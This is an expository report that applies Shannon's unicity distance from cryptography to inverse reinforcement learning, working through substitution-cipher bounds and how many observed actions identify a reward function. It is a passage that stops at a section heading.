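# How much observed behaviour identifies a reward function: Shannon's unicity distance applied to inverse reinforcement learning

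## Keys, rewards and the question they share

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. A reward function represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to each thing that can happen to the agent. Suppose an observer has watched the agent make a thousand decisions. Can the observer tell what the agent wants? If not, would another thousand decisions help?

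Cryptographers met the same kind of question much earlier. A cipher uses a key, a secret setting that sender and receiver share, to turn a message into unreadable ciphertext. Someone who intercepts the ciphertext and knows the type of cipher can, given unlimited time, try every key and discard those that produce gibberish. If the ciphertext is short, many wrong keys also produce readable text. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out roughly how long the ciphertext must be before only one key remains. This length, called the unicity distance, is the uncertainty about the key, in bits, divided by how many fewer bits each letter of the language carries, on average, than a letter of random text.

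Like a key, a reward function is a hidden setting, and an agent produces behaviour by applying it. Shannon's division might therefore give the number of actions an observer must see before only one reward function remains possible. No published work appears to define a unicity distance for inverse reinforcement learning, so the calculation has to be built from standard identities of information theory, and the result does not have the standing of a published theorem.

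Shannon's calculation measures information, without accounting for the work needed to find the key. Even when only one key is consistent with the intercepted text, finding it may be impractical, and the same is true of rewards. The online post *IRL is hard* describes an environment in which, assuming public-key cryptography exists, inferring the agent's goal is computationally intractable even though only one bit of that goal is unknown. The rest of this report assumes that the observer, like Shannon's cryptanalyst, has unlimited computing power.

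### Uncertainty in bits

Two coins look alike, but one lands heads with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly, and an observer tries to tell which coin it is.

Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty. For an unknown X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

With two equally likely coins this comes to 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A thousand equally likely possibilities give just under 10 bits. For the same number of possibilities, unequal probabilities always give fewer bits than equal ones, because the observer can already guess better than chance.

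Now the coin lands heads. The odds move to three to one in favour of the first coin, and the entropy of a three-to-one guess is 0.81 bits. Tails would have moved the odds just as far the other way. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once the observer has seen Y, and here it is 0.81 bits. When X is a key or a reward function and Y is the data so far, a plainer name is the remaining uncertainty; Shannon's word was equivocation. The difference between the two figures is the mutual information:

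I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

This is the leakage of one toss, the average amount it reveals about which coin is in play. Two tosses together leak 0.33 bits, a little less than twice 0.19, because the second partly repeats what the first revealed. No number of tosses brings complete certainty. Each head in excess of tails triples the odds on the first coin, so a typical run of twenty tosses of that coin, with fifteen heads and five tails, puts them at 59,049 to one. That is enough for most purposes, and whenever the source of the data is noisy, "enough data" has to mean enough to make one answer very probable rather than certain.

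### Agents, environments and rewards

A robot moves on a floor of nine tiles, three by three. Its state is the tile it stands on, and its actions are the four moves up, down, left and right. Transition probabilities specify where each action leads. Here every move succeeds, except that a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A discount factor, here 0.9, multiplies the value of a reward once for every step the robot has to wait for it. Together these make up what *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls the environment, which includes everything except the reward function. Adding the reward function gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world whose next state depends only on the present state and the action.

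The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the top right tile, which ends the run, and no reward otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. An optimal agent follows a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. From the centre tile, going up or right brings the robot to the corner on its second move, for a discounted reward of 0.9. Going down or left first delays arrival until the fourth move, which reduces the discounted reward to 0.9³, or about 0.73. An optimal robot in the centre therefore goes up or right, and because the two are equally good, it can choose between them with any probabilities.

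Few real agents are so reliable. A softmax agent picks better actions more often without always picking the best. If Q(s,a) stands for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the agent chooses a with probability

P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β sets how sharply the agent tells good actions from bad. At β = 10 the robot in the centre goes up 42% of the time, right 42%, and down or left 8% each. As β falls towards zero its moves become random, and as β grows they approach optimal ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this agent Boltzmann-rational. They report that most current algorithms assume either this model, or optimal behaviour, or a third model in which the agent also gains something from keeping its choices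 random. They doubt that any of the three describes people well.

### From behaviour back to reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and learns a policy that collects more of them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem for an environment whose reward function is missing. An observer has either the agent's policy or a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and the actions taken in them, and must find the reward function that best explains the agent's behaviour.

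Stuart Russell named and posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). The applications he had in mind included computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write the reward function down in advance. According to Arora and Doshi, he also argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the goal behind it stays the same. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms take the whole policy as known, and the third works from a finite set of trajectories. In every case Ng and Russell found that a large set of rewards fit,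 a problem they called degeneracy. Control theorists had worked on the related problem of inverse optimal control since the 1960s, and economists were already inferring preferences from purchases.

How much the degeneracy matters depends on the observer's goal. One early project recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. If the helicopter flies well, it doesn't matter whether the inferred reward matches what the pilot had in mind. It does matter in Amin and Singh's example of an experimental psychologist watching a mouse in a maze, because the psychologist is studying the mouse's motives. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction and write mainly for observers who want to understand motives. The question about a thousand decisions is also about motives.

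### The correspondence

| Cipher | Watched agent | On the tiled floor |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Reward function | Which tile pays |
| Ciphertext | Actions | The robot's moves |
| Cipher | Planner | "Take a shortest route and toss a coin between equal ones" |
| Language statistics | Regularity of purposeful behaviour | The robot does not wander |

The term "planner" comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), where it means the map from a reward function to behaviour, including all the agent's biases and errors. An observer of people does not know their planner, whereas a cryptanalyst normally knows the cipher. This difficulty is serious enough to need a separate case.

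The last row of the table shows what makes it possible to rule out keys and reward functions. A cryptanalyst can reject a key if the text it decrypts is not English, and an observer can reject a reward function if it would make the agent's moves pointless. If the agent moved at random whatever the reward, no record of its moves would reveal anything about the reward.

A single move gives a numerical example of the correspondence. Suppose the observer knows that one of the eight outer tiles holds the reward, each with equal probability, and that the robot is optimal and chooses between equally good moves with a fair coin. The hidden setting, here the rewarded tile, then has 3 bits of entropy. The robot starts in the centre and moves right, which leaves only the three tiles of the right-hand column possible. The middle tile has probability 1/2, because a robot heading there would always have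 moved right. Each corner has probability 1/4, because a robot heading there would have moved right only half the time. The remaining entropy is 1.5 bits, so one move has revealed half of the original 3 bits.

The parallel is not exact. The first difference is that the observer in this example saw where the robot was standing as well as how it moved, while Shannon's cryptanalyst has only the ciphertext. The lecture notes *Cryptography and Information* (2005) distinguish the ciphertext-only case, where the remaining uncertainty about the key K given the ciphertext C is H(K|C), from a known-plaintext attack, where the cryptanalyst also has the message M and the remaining uncertainty is H(K|M,C). An agent's action depends on its reward function, the state it faces and any chance in its choice. If the reward function is the key, the state and the chance element together correspond to the message.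 The observer usually sees the state but never the chance element, which is close to the position of a cryptanalyst who knows part of the message.

Letter statistics give a cryptanalyst one average figure for a whole language, but someone observing an agent has to account for its state, because the leakage of an action depends on the state in which the agent takes it. A robot at the closed end of a corridor will walk out whichever distant tile it is heading for, so that move leaks nothing about its goal, while a move at a crossroads may leak a good deal.

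### Four questions and two kinds of ignorance

The same four questions apply to every case, from a newspaper cryptogram to a large language model:

1. What is hidden, and how many bits does it hold?
2. How many bits does each observation reveal?
3. Does a finite amount of data suffice?
4. What does no amount of data reveal?

The first needs care with rewards. A cipher has a finite list of keys, but a reward function consists of real numbers, and an exact real number can take infinitely many bits to specify. A count is therefore possible only for a finite list of candidates or to a stated precision.

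The third and fourth questions separate two meanings of calling a reward function "not identified". Either the data so far are too few to determine it, or no amount of such data would be enough. Economists have distinguished the two since Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps. The first infers the probability distribution that produced the observations, and the second infers the economic behaviour behind that distribution. To isolate the second step, Koopmans assumed the distribution was fully known, which no finite sample can achieve, and asked what would still be in doubt. For an observed agent, the first step infers the policy from actions and the second infers the reward from the policy. More observation helps with the first step, but once the observer knows the policy exactly, further observation in the same environment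 adds no information about the reward.

With the coins, a few dozen tosses make clear which one is in play. Suppose the observer also wants to know whether the mint struck the coin in an odd or an even year, and the year doesn't affect how it lands. That is also 1 bit, but no number of tosses gives any information about it. Similarly, on the tiled floor, an optimal robot's routes can reveal which tile carries the reward but not whether the reward is 1 or 2, because the robot would take the same routes either way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that if two reward functions lead to identical expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

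Writing on inverse reinforcement learning does not always distinguish ambiguity caused by too little data from ambiguity that remains when the data are complete. When Arora and Doshi explain why many rewards fit, they mention together that the observer usually has a small set of trajectories and that the observer may have a policy. More observation of the same behaviour can make up for a small set of trajectories, but it cannot help an observer who already has the complete policy and still cannot choose between two rewards.

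Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, observes that statistical problems shrink as the sample grows, while identification problems can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or by a new process that produces different kinds of data. When some of the data are missing, for example, a larger sample also contains more missing data, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out. For the observer of the robot, a stronger assumption might be that every rewarded tile has a reward of exactly 1. A different kind of data might come from moving the walls and watching the robot find its way again.

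## A substitution cipher: where the formula comes from and how well it works

A newspaper cryptogram is usually a simple substitution cipher. The setter replaces each letter of the alphabet with another and uses the same replacements throughout, so the key is the list of replacements. There are 26! such lists, about 4 × 10²⁶, and if the setter picks one at random, the key has log₂ 26! = 88.4 bits of entropy. A Caesar cipher is the special case in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. It has only 26 keys, or 4.7 bits.

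Shannon's estimate of how much text a cryptanalyst needs to find the key combines a theorem with an assumption. The theorem limits how fast any ordinary cipher can reveal its key. The assumption is about what deciphering with the wrong key produces, and no cipher in use satisfies it exactly.

### A limit on leakage

Write M for a message of N letters, K for the key and C for the ciphertext. The sender chooses the key without regard to the message, so the two uncertainties add up: H(M,K) = H(M) + H(K). Anyone who knows the message and the key can work out the ciphertext, and anyone who knows the ciphertext and the key can work out the message. The pair (M,K) therefore holds exactly as much information as the pair (C,K), which gives H(M) + H(K) = H(C) + H(K|C). Rearranged, this is the identity in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, where Shannon writes H(K|C) as H_E(K):

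H(K|C) = H(K) + H(M) − H(C).

The leakage, H(K) − H(K|C), is thus H(C) − H(M). Ciphertext is less predictable than the message, and this difference in entropy is the amount of information the ciphertext reveals about the key.

How large can the difference be? A string of N letters holds at most N log₂ 26 bits, or 4.7 per letter, and it holds that much only if every string is equally likely. English holds far less. Hellman (1977), in *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography*, takes it to carry about 1.5 bits per letter in long texts, which leaves a redundancy D of 3.2 bits per letter. If D_N stands for the total redundancy of an N-letter message, N log₂ 26 − H(M), then

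H(K) − H(K|C) ≤ D_N.

In addition to the identity's conditions, the inequality requires that there be no more possible ciphertexts than strings of message letters. This holds for any cipher that Shannon calls closed, meaning that every key connects each possible ciphertext to some message. Simple substitution is closed.

Given the figure of 3.2 bits per letter for English, 27 letters can leak at most 86.4 bits, which is less than the 88.4 bits in the key. This proves that no cryptanalyst can be sure of the whole key from 27 letters of typical text. But the inequality gives only an upper limit on leakage, and a cipher may leak more slowly or not at all.

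### What wrong keys do

To get from a minimum to an estimate, Shannon imagined what he called a random cipher. Suppose that about 2^(RN) messages of N letters make sense, where R is the 1.5 bits that a letter of English carries, and that these are equally likely. Suppose also that deciphering with a wrong key produces a string picked at random from all the possible strings, of which there are 2^(4.7N). A wrong key then yields readable text with probability 2^(−ND). There are 2^H(K) − 1 wrong keys, so the expected number of spurious ones is

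(2^H(K) − 1) × 2^(−ND) ≈ 2^(H(K) − ND).

For a substitution cipher on English this comes to about 22 million spurious keys at 20 letters, 4 at 27 letters, 0.4 at 28 and a millionth of a millionth at 40. Each extra letter divides the number by about nine. The expected number passes through one where ND = H(K), so

N = H(K)/D = 88.4/3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

This crossover is the unicity distance. It is a convenient reference point, but the key is still uncertain there. With one spurious key expected, the chance that none has survived is only 37%, and a cryptanalyst who picks at random among the surviving keys is right 63% of the time. That success rate rises to 95% with one more letter and to over 99% with two.

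The curve is less steep when each observation reveals little about the key. The two biased coins of the earlier example are a substitution cipher on a two-letter alphabet, with a one-bit key that determines which side is more common. The redundancy is 0.19 bits per toss, so H(K)/D is 5.3 tosses. Yet after five tosses, an observer who names the likelier coin is wrong in about 10% of runs. Van Tilburg and Boekee, in *Divergence Bounds on Key Equivocation and Error Probability in Cryptanalysis*, found an error rate of about 12% at the unicity distance for a range of two-letter languages of this kind. They proposed replacing the unicity distance with the length of text at which the error rate falls to a stated value. That seems the better definition whenever the evidence is noisy, because anyone who quotes a distance must also state the error rate they accept.

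### What survives without the assumption

Hellman asked how much of this holds for ciphers that are not random, and proved that for any cipher that enciphers and deciphers uniquely, averaged over ciphertexts,

expected number of spurious keys ≥ 2^(H(K) − ND) − 1.

His proof assumes that all keys are equally likely, and so are all meaningful messages. Paul Beauchemin and Gilles Brassard removed that restriction in *A Generalization of Hellman's Extension to Shannon's Approach to Cryptography* (1988). If n spurious keys fit a ciphertext, n + 1 keys remain possible, so the uncertainty about the key is at most log₂(n + 1). Averaging over ciphertexts gives H(K|C) ≤ log₂(n̄ + 1), where n̄ is the average number of spurious keys. Combining this with Shannon's inequality, H(K|C) ≥ H(K) − ND, gives the bound.

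The average number of spurious keys can be high even when many ciphertexts have none, because a few ciphertexts could have enormous numbers of them. Hellman therefore also bounded the probability that the number is small. For any cipher with an 88.4-bit key, the chance that fewer than a thousand spurious keys survive after 20 letters of English is at most about one in 22,000.

Hellman concluded that random ciphers are "essentially the worst possible" for the sender, because they leave about as few spurious keys as any cipher can. H(K)/D is therefore close to a best case for the cryptanalyst. Many keys must still fit when the ciphertext is shorter than this, but for longer ciphertexts Hellman's lower bound on the number of spurious keys is zero, and some ciphers may still have any number of them.

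Nair and Yuen (2007), in *Comment on "Exposed-Key Weakness of Alpha-Eta"*, make the same point about a quantum encryption system. Two other researchers had argued, by analogy with Shannon's random cipher, that an eavesdropper could find the system's key from enough ciphertext. Nair and Yuen reply that the known results for actual ciphers are lower bounds on the number of spurious keys, while a claim that a cipher is broken needs an upper bound. They add that Shannon's calculation averages over a huge collection of ciphers, and any one cipher may behave differently.

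This objection matters for rewards because, without something like the random-cipher assumption, a calculation like Shannon's gives only a minimum amount of behaviour, which may not be enough to identify the reward function. Many reward functions must still fit any smaller amount.

### The formula against real text

Shannon expected the assumption to work because real ciphers scramble text in complicated ways and the structure of English is complicated too, so decrypting with a wrong key usually produces something close to random letters. He checked this by hand on a Caesar cipher, which has only 26 keys. He picked a passage at random from a book, beginning "creases to", and used published frequency tables to calculate the probability of every possible reading at each length of text. His uncertainties are in decimal digits; the table gives them in bits.

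| Letters intercepted | Likeliest reading | Correct reading | Remaining uncertainty | Random-cipher prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 | E, 13% | C, 3% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | TI, 28% | CR, 4% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | PER, 44% | CRE, 11% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | PERN, 63% | CREA, 37% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | CREAS, 100% | CREAS, 100% | 0 | 0.1 |

The uncertainty falls steadily while the most likely reading keeps changing. After four letters, a wrong key is still favoured by nearly two to one, and the fifth letter eliminates it. Shannon thought the result agreed quite well with the random cipher's prediction, particularly since the prediction is for an average over many cryptograms and he had worked out only one.

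The plain formula is much less accurate here than the last column suggests. Dividing 4.7 bits by 3.2 bits per letter gives about 1.5 letters, but the cryptogram took five letters to solve. English has a redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter only when the reader can see a long stretch of the preceding text. The first letter of a fragment has no context, and in Shannon's example it revealed only 0.6 bits of the key. Shannon called this an end effect and corrected for it by shifting the line that represents redundancy, but for a small key the correction is larger than the estimate.

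For simple substitution on English, Shannon calculated a unicity point of about 27 letters. Experience with real cryptograms placed it between 20 and 30 letters. A cryptogram of thirty letters nearly always has one solution, while for one of twenty it is usually easy to find several. The cryptologist William Friedman, whom Hellman quotes, thought that practically any sensible message of 25 letters or more could be solved. Hellman found the agreement remarkable for only a model. Nair and Yuen are less impressed, and suspect that the statistics of English are so peculiar that almost any cipher applied to it is weak.

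Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge solutions that people had proposed. Enthusiasts had claimed to find hidden messages in the works of Shakespeare, often by applying complicated methods to very little text. If the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, a key that makes sense of it is trustworthy. If the text is shorter, or about as long, Shannon considered the solution highly suspicious, because other keys would probably have made sense of the text too. The same suspicion would apply to a motive that someone infers from a few actions.

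### The part of the key that never appears

The figure of 28 letters is less well supported than its agreement with experience suggests. In the introduction to his paper, Shannon puts log₁₀ 26! at about 20, divides by a redundancy of 0.7 decimal digits per letter, and gets about 30 letters. The logarithm is actually about 27. *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (Diffie, 2015) points out the same error in the 1945 report on which the paper was based. Dividing the correct value by Shannon's redundancy gives 38 letters, well outside the range he observed.

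A correction that Shannon called key appearance brings the estimate back to 27. A short message does not use the whole alphabet. If it contains no Q, the ciphertext cannot depend on what the key does to Q. He therefore counted only as much of the key as a message of a given length would typically use.

Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, calculates exactly how much of the key affects the ciphertext. If a message contains d different letters, that part holds log₂(26 × 25 × … × (26 − d + 1)) bits. The remaining log₂((26 − d)!) bits stay hidden even from someone who has both the message and the ciphertext. ATTACKATDAWN uses seven different letters, so only 31.6 of the key's 88.4 bits affect the ciphertext. According to a table that van Tilburg and Boekee reproduce, 15 letters of English text contain about 10 different letters on average, and 30 contain between 14 and 15.

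These averages make it possible to apply Shannon's correction to Hellman's redundancy as well:

| Redundancy per letter | Counting the whole key | Counting only the part in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 bits (Shannon's 0.7 decimal digits) | 38 letters | 27 letters |
| 3.2 bits (Hellman) | 28 letters | about 13 letters |

The last entry is a rough calculation that ignores end effects, and it is clearly too low, since Shannon reports that quite a number of texts will generally fit a 15-letter cryptogram. A redundancy of 3.2 bits is too high for such short fragments. The familiar figure of 28 letters therefore seems to be accurate partly because two errors cancel. Its calculation includes parts of the key that the message never uses, and it assumes that short texts are as redundant as long ones.

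In a version of the paper revised in November 2026, Lin measured how often a short text has a single solution. The sender and the cryptanalyst own the same six novels, among them *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and the sender enciphers a passage from one of them. Substitution preserves the pattern of repeated letters, so the cryptanalyst can identify the passage if and only if no other passage of that length has the same pattern. Lin checked all 2,772,123 distinct passages of 18 letters and found that 99.2% were unique. The share of unique passages also passed 99% at 18 letters in artificial text that Lin generated from public tables of letter frequencies, even when the tables covered only single letters. Tables of longer letter groups brought the predictions closer to the novels across the whole range of lengths, although the best version still predicted only half the ambiguity that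 remained at 18 letters.

Lin's figure of 18 letters is for a cryptanalyst who has to distinguish fewer than three million passages, not for English in general. At 1.5 bits per letter, there would be about 134 million sensible strings of 18 letters, and having more candidates makes it more likely that several fit the same ciphertext. Lin's result is therefore consistent with Shannon's remark that 20 letters usually allow several solutions. But the smaller number of candidates does not explain the whole gap between 18 and 28 letters. Lin shows that no value for the redundancy of English could bring H(K)/D down to 18, because even text that carried no information would need 88.4/4.7, or nearly 19 letters.

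The rest of the explanation is that Lin counts messages and the formula counts keys. An 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, so at least 8! = 40,320 keys fit even when only one message does. The number is usually far higher, because a typical English passage of that length contains about eleven different letters, and the other fifteen can be arranged in over a trillion ways.

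Hellman had drawn the distinction in 1977. A spurious message is a wrong message that some key produces from the ciphertext, while a spurious key is any wrong key that gives a sensible message, even the correct one. There are never more spurious messages than spurious keys, and there may be far fewer. His extreme example is a cipher in which every key leaves the message unchanged. The cryptanalyst reads the message at once but never learns anything about the key, however long it is. In the identity, H(C) equals H(M), so the leakage is zero.

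Cryptanalysts can usually ignore the difference, because they want the message. Recovering every entry in the key takes a much longer message. A message must contain 25 different letters to fix the whole key, and 1,000 letters of English contain only 24.6 on average, according to van Tilburg and Boekee's table. Dunham (1980), in *Bounds on message equivocation for simple substitution ciphers*, and later Borissov and Lee, in *Bounds on Key Appearance Equivocation for Substitution Ciphers*, worked out how fast the hidden part of the key shrinks when letters are independent. The rate depends on the two rarest letters. In the frequency table that Shannon used, J, Q and Z each make up about 0.1% of English, so the hidden part eventually halves only about once every 350 letters.

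Someone inferring motives wants to recover the key, which is harder than reading the message. A psychologist watching a mouse in a maze does not see what it would want in places it never has the chance to reach, just as a codebreaker does not see how a cipher encodes Q when the message contains no Q.

### What the ciphertext determines and what the reader supplies

Lin's test by patterns works because simple substitution is what Shannon called a pure cipher. In a pure cipher, all keys are equally likely, and enciphering with one key, deciphering with a second and enciphering with a third is always equivalent to enciphering once with some key. Simple substitution qualifies because three rearrangements of the alphabet in a row produce another rearrangement, and the Caesar cipher is also pure.

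Shannon proved that the possible messages of a pure cipher fall into separate groups, called residue classes, and that the ciphertext reveals which class the message is in and nothing more. In his example, the ciphertext XCPPGCFQ, the second and sixth letters match, and so do the third and fourth. ABCCDBEF has the same pattern, so the two are the same problem to a cryptanalyst. In a Caesar cipher, the steps from each letter to the next define the class.

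The ciphertext does not change the relative odds of plaintexts in the same class. EYE and DID have the same pattern, so if EYE was twice as likely as DID before the interception, it is still twice as likely afterwards. A cryptanalyst can prefer one to the other only by knowing English, or by knowing who sent the message and why. For a long message this knowledge is usually enough to identify the plaintext, since a class rarely contains more than one string that anyone would write. Even then, the ciphertext only narrows the possibilities to a class, and the cryptanalyst needs prior knowledge to choose within it. Rewards that share a policy form similar classes, so an observer's preference for one reward over another in the same class must also come from prior knowledge.

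Shannon showed that the cryptanalyst faces the same problem whichever key of a pure cipher was used, so one distance can serve for all keys. Rewards also need not share this property. On the tiled floor, the first move raises the probability of the true tile to 1/2 if it is in the middle of a side but only to 1/4 if it is a corner. A single distance for rewards would therefore be an average over easier and harder cases.

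### Ciphers that no amount of text solves

If a language has no redundancy, D is zero and H(K)/D is infinite. If the senders write strings of random letters, each independent and equally likely, every key turns the ciphertext into an equally acceptable message, and the cryptanalyst learns nothing about the key from any amount of text. Shannon called a cipher ideal if the remaining uncertainty never approaches zero however much text the cryptanalyst intercepts, and strongly ideal if it stays at H(K). He noted that senders of English can move towards this condition by removing redundancy before they encipher. He estimated that leaving out the vowels would make the unicity distance three or four times as long.

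A cipher can be strongly ideal even when the language is redundant. Shannon's general condition is that enciphering a message with any key and deciphering the result with any other produces an equally probable message. A highly predictable language can meet this condition if the cipher leaves its regularities intact.

Redundancy helps the cryptanalyst only if deciphering with a wrong key disturbs it. Hellman describes a language in which all 26 letters are equally common and the writer chooses them independently, but writes each one three times, as in FFFXXXLLLAAA. Two letters out of three are predictable, which gives a redundancy of 3.1 bits per letter, almost the same as English. For a simple substitution cipher with all 26! keys, H(K)/D is again 28 letters. But substitution turns triplets into triplets, so every key deciphers the text into valid text in the language. The leakage is therefore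 zero, and the true unicity distance is infinite. If the sender shuffles the positions of the letters instead, the triplets break up, wrong keys fail to restore them, and H(K)/D becomes a good estimate again.

A cryptanalyst can also recover most of a key but never the rest, however much text is available. For a language with the letter frequencies of English but with each letter independent of the others, Hellman's figures imply a redundancy of about 0.53 bits per letter, so H(K)/D is roughly 167 letters. With only frequencies to go by, the cryptanalyst finds it hardest to tell apart keys that differ by exchanging two letters of nearly equal frequency. Blom (1979), in *Bounds on key equivocation for simple substitution ciphers*, proved that in languages of this type the closest frequencies, and not the redundancy, determine how quickly the last uncertainty about the key disappears. If J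 and Z were exactly equally common, and every other letter had a frequency of its own, the cryptanalyst would eventually work out the rest of the key but never which of the two remaining symbols stood for J. One bit of uncertainty would remain after any amount of text, although the formula would still give 167 letters.

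## A noisy chooser with a thousand possible rewards: the formula carried over

Suppose an observer knows an agent's environment and planner, so only the reward function is hidden, and has a list of candidate rewards with a probability for each. This is the closest that someone watching an agent comes to the position of Shannon's cryptanalyst, and Shannon's limit on leakage carries over almost unchanged. The derivation below and the worked figures without a named source are this report's own, but every step of the derivation is a standard identity.

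### How much a trajectory can reveal

Write R for the reward function, and s_t and a_t for the state and action at step t. What a trajectory reveals about R is the sum of what each state and each action adds to everything before it. The states add nothing. In a known environment the next state depends only on chance and on the present state and action, which the observer has already seen. If the reward also had no influence on where the agent started, only the actions count:

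H(R) − H(R | trajectory) = Σ [H(a_t | history) − H(a_t | s_t, R)].

Here the history is everything up to and including s_t. The first entropy in the brackets is the observer's uncertainty about the next action. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the observer knew the reward, because the agent makes errors or chooses at random. The difference is the leakage at that step.

If the agent has |A| actions to choose from, the first entropy is at most log₂|A|, so a step leaks at most

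D_t = log₂|A| − H(a_t | s_t, R).

This quantity plays the part of redundancy, because it measures how far the agent's behaviour falls short of random. Writing D for its average over the steps, n steps leak at most nD bits, and the observer can be certain of the reward only if

n ≥ H(R)/D.

We can check the formula on the robot on the tiled floor. It has four moves, so log₂|A| is 2 bits. If the robot is optimal and starts in the centre, it chooses at random between two moves when the reward is in a corner (1 bit) and has only one best move when the reward is in the middle of a side (0 bits). The average is 0.5 bits, so the first move reveals 1.5 bits, which matches the result from counting the possibilities. For the softmax robot at β = 10, the corresponding entropies are 1.62 and 1.38 bits, which average 1.5 bits, so its first move reveals only 0.5 bits, a third as much.

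The second entropy in the formula is calculated for an agent with a fixed policy. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) measured leakage about reward parameters in the same way, both for a fixed softmax agent and for one that was still learning which actions were rewarding. When actions had no influence on the outcome, the fixed agent revealed nothing, but the learning agent still revealed its preferences because it changed its behaviour after seeing the outcome. For a learning agent, the second entropy must also account for the history.

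### Ten bits, two options at a time

A diner has one of 1,024 possible sets of tastes, all equally likely, so identifying the hidden reward takes 10 bits. At each meal the diner chooses between two dishes, and half of the possible tastes favour each dish. A diner who always picks the preferred dish reveals 1 bit per meal. If each new pair of dishes also splits the remaining candidates in half, ten meals are enough to identify the reward.

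Suppose the diner picks the preferred dish only 90% of the time. Each choice then has an entropy of 0.47 bits for someone who knows the diner's tastes, which leaves a redundancy of 0.53 bits. Dividing ten bits by 0.53 gives a minimum of 19 choices for the observer. If the diner picks the preferred dish 60% of the time, the redundancy is 0.029 bits and the minimum is 345 choices.

These are minimums. To find a number that is enough, suppose that each candidate's favourite dish at each meal is the result of a separate coin toss, and that the observer names whichever candidate agrees with the most choices. A wrong candidate then differs from the true one at about half the meals, and it can match the true one's score only if the diner errs in at least half of those. If the diner is right with probability p, the chance of this after n meals is at most

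(½ + √(p(1 − p)))ⁿ,

which is 0.8ⁿ for p = 0.9. There are 1,023 wrong candidates, so the chance that any of them does as well as the true one is at most 1,023 × 0.8ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 45 choices.

| Diner is right | Most that a choice can leak | Choices needed, at least | Choices that suffice for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 19 | 45 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 53 | 144 |
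| 60% | 0.029 bits | 345 | 978 |

The last column overstates the number of choices needed. It uses the union bound, which adds up the chances for all the wrong candidates and so counts some failures many times. In the few runs where a 90% diner makes unusually many mistakes, the sum exceeds one. Capping it at one in those runs reduces the number of choices from 45 to 33.

The relative gap between the minimum and the sufficient number of choices also shrinks as the list of candidates grows. In communication theory, the 90% diner is a noisy channel with a capacity of 0.53 bits per use, and the candidates are the messages. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem implies that, with random splits, the ratio of the number of choices needed to H(R)/D approaches 1 as the list grows, at any accepted error rate above zero.

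Leakage falls steeply as the diner's choices approach chance. For a diner who is right with probability ½ + δ, a choice leaks about 2.9δ² bits when δ is small, so halving δ quadruples the data needed. A softmax agent's accuracy depends on the stakes. The same agent might be right 90% of the time when one option is much better and 60% of the time when the difference is about a fifth as large. A single choice of the first kind can then reveal as much as 18 of the second. The number of decisions observed is therefore of little use without knowing how much they mattered to the agent.

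### When the minimum is not enough

The lower bound holds for any list of candidates, because it assumes only that an action cannot carry more than log₂|A| bits. The sufficient number also requires wrong rewards to predict different actions from the true one. The random splits guaranteed this, much as Shannon's random cipher guaranteed that wrong keys would produce gibberish.

Real choices may split the candidates unevenly. If only one candidate in sixteen prefers the second dish, the observer can already guess what a 90% diner will do, and the choice reveals 0.14 bits instead of 0.53. The redundancy is the same as before, so H(R)/D is still 19, but the observer learns at about a quarter of the rate. If all the candidates prefer the same dish, the choice reveals nothing. If the 1,024 candidates come in pairs that predict exactly the same choices, the observer can learn only 9 of the 10 bits,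 however many choices they see, but the formula still gives 19 choices.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which no amount of data rules out a wrong reward function. Each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one reward function only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. If the first is true, a demonstrator who always answers correctly always answers 0, which is also consistent with the second reward function.

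Whether the second reward remains plausible depends on how the planner breaks ties. A demonstrator who regards both answers as correct might always give the first one, in which case no amount of data could distinguish the two rewards. But if the observer knows that the demonstrator tosses a coin between equally good answers, twenty zeros in a row raise the odds favouring the first reward over the second by a factor of about a million.

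### A precedent in language learning

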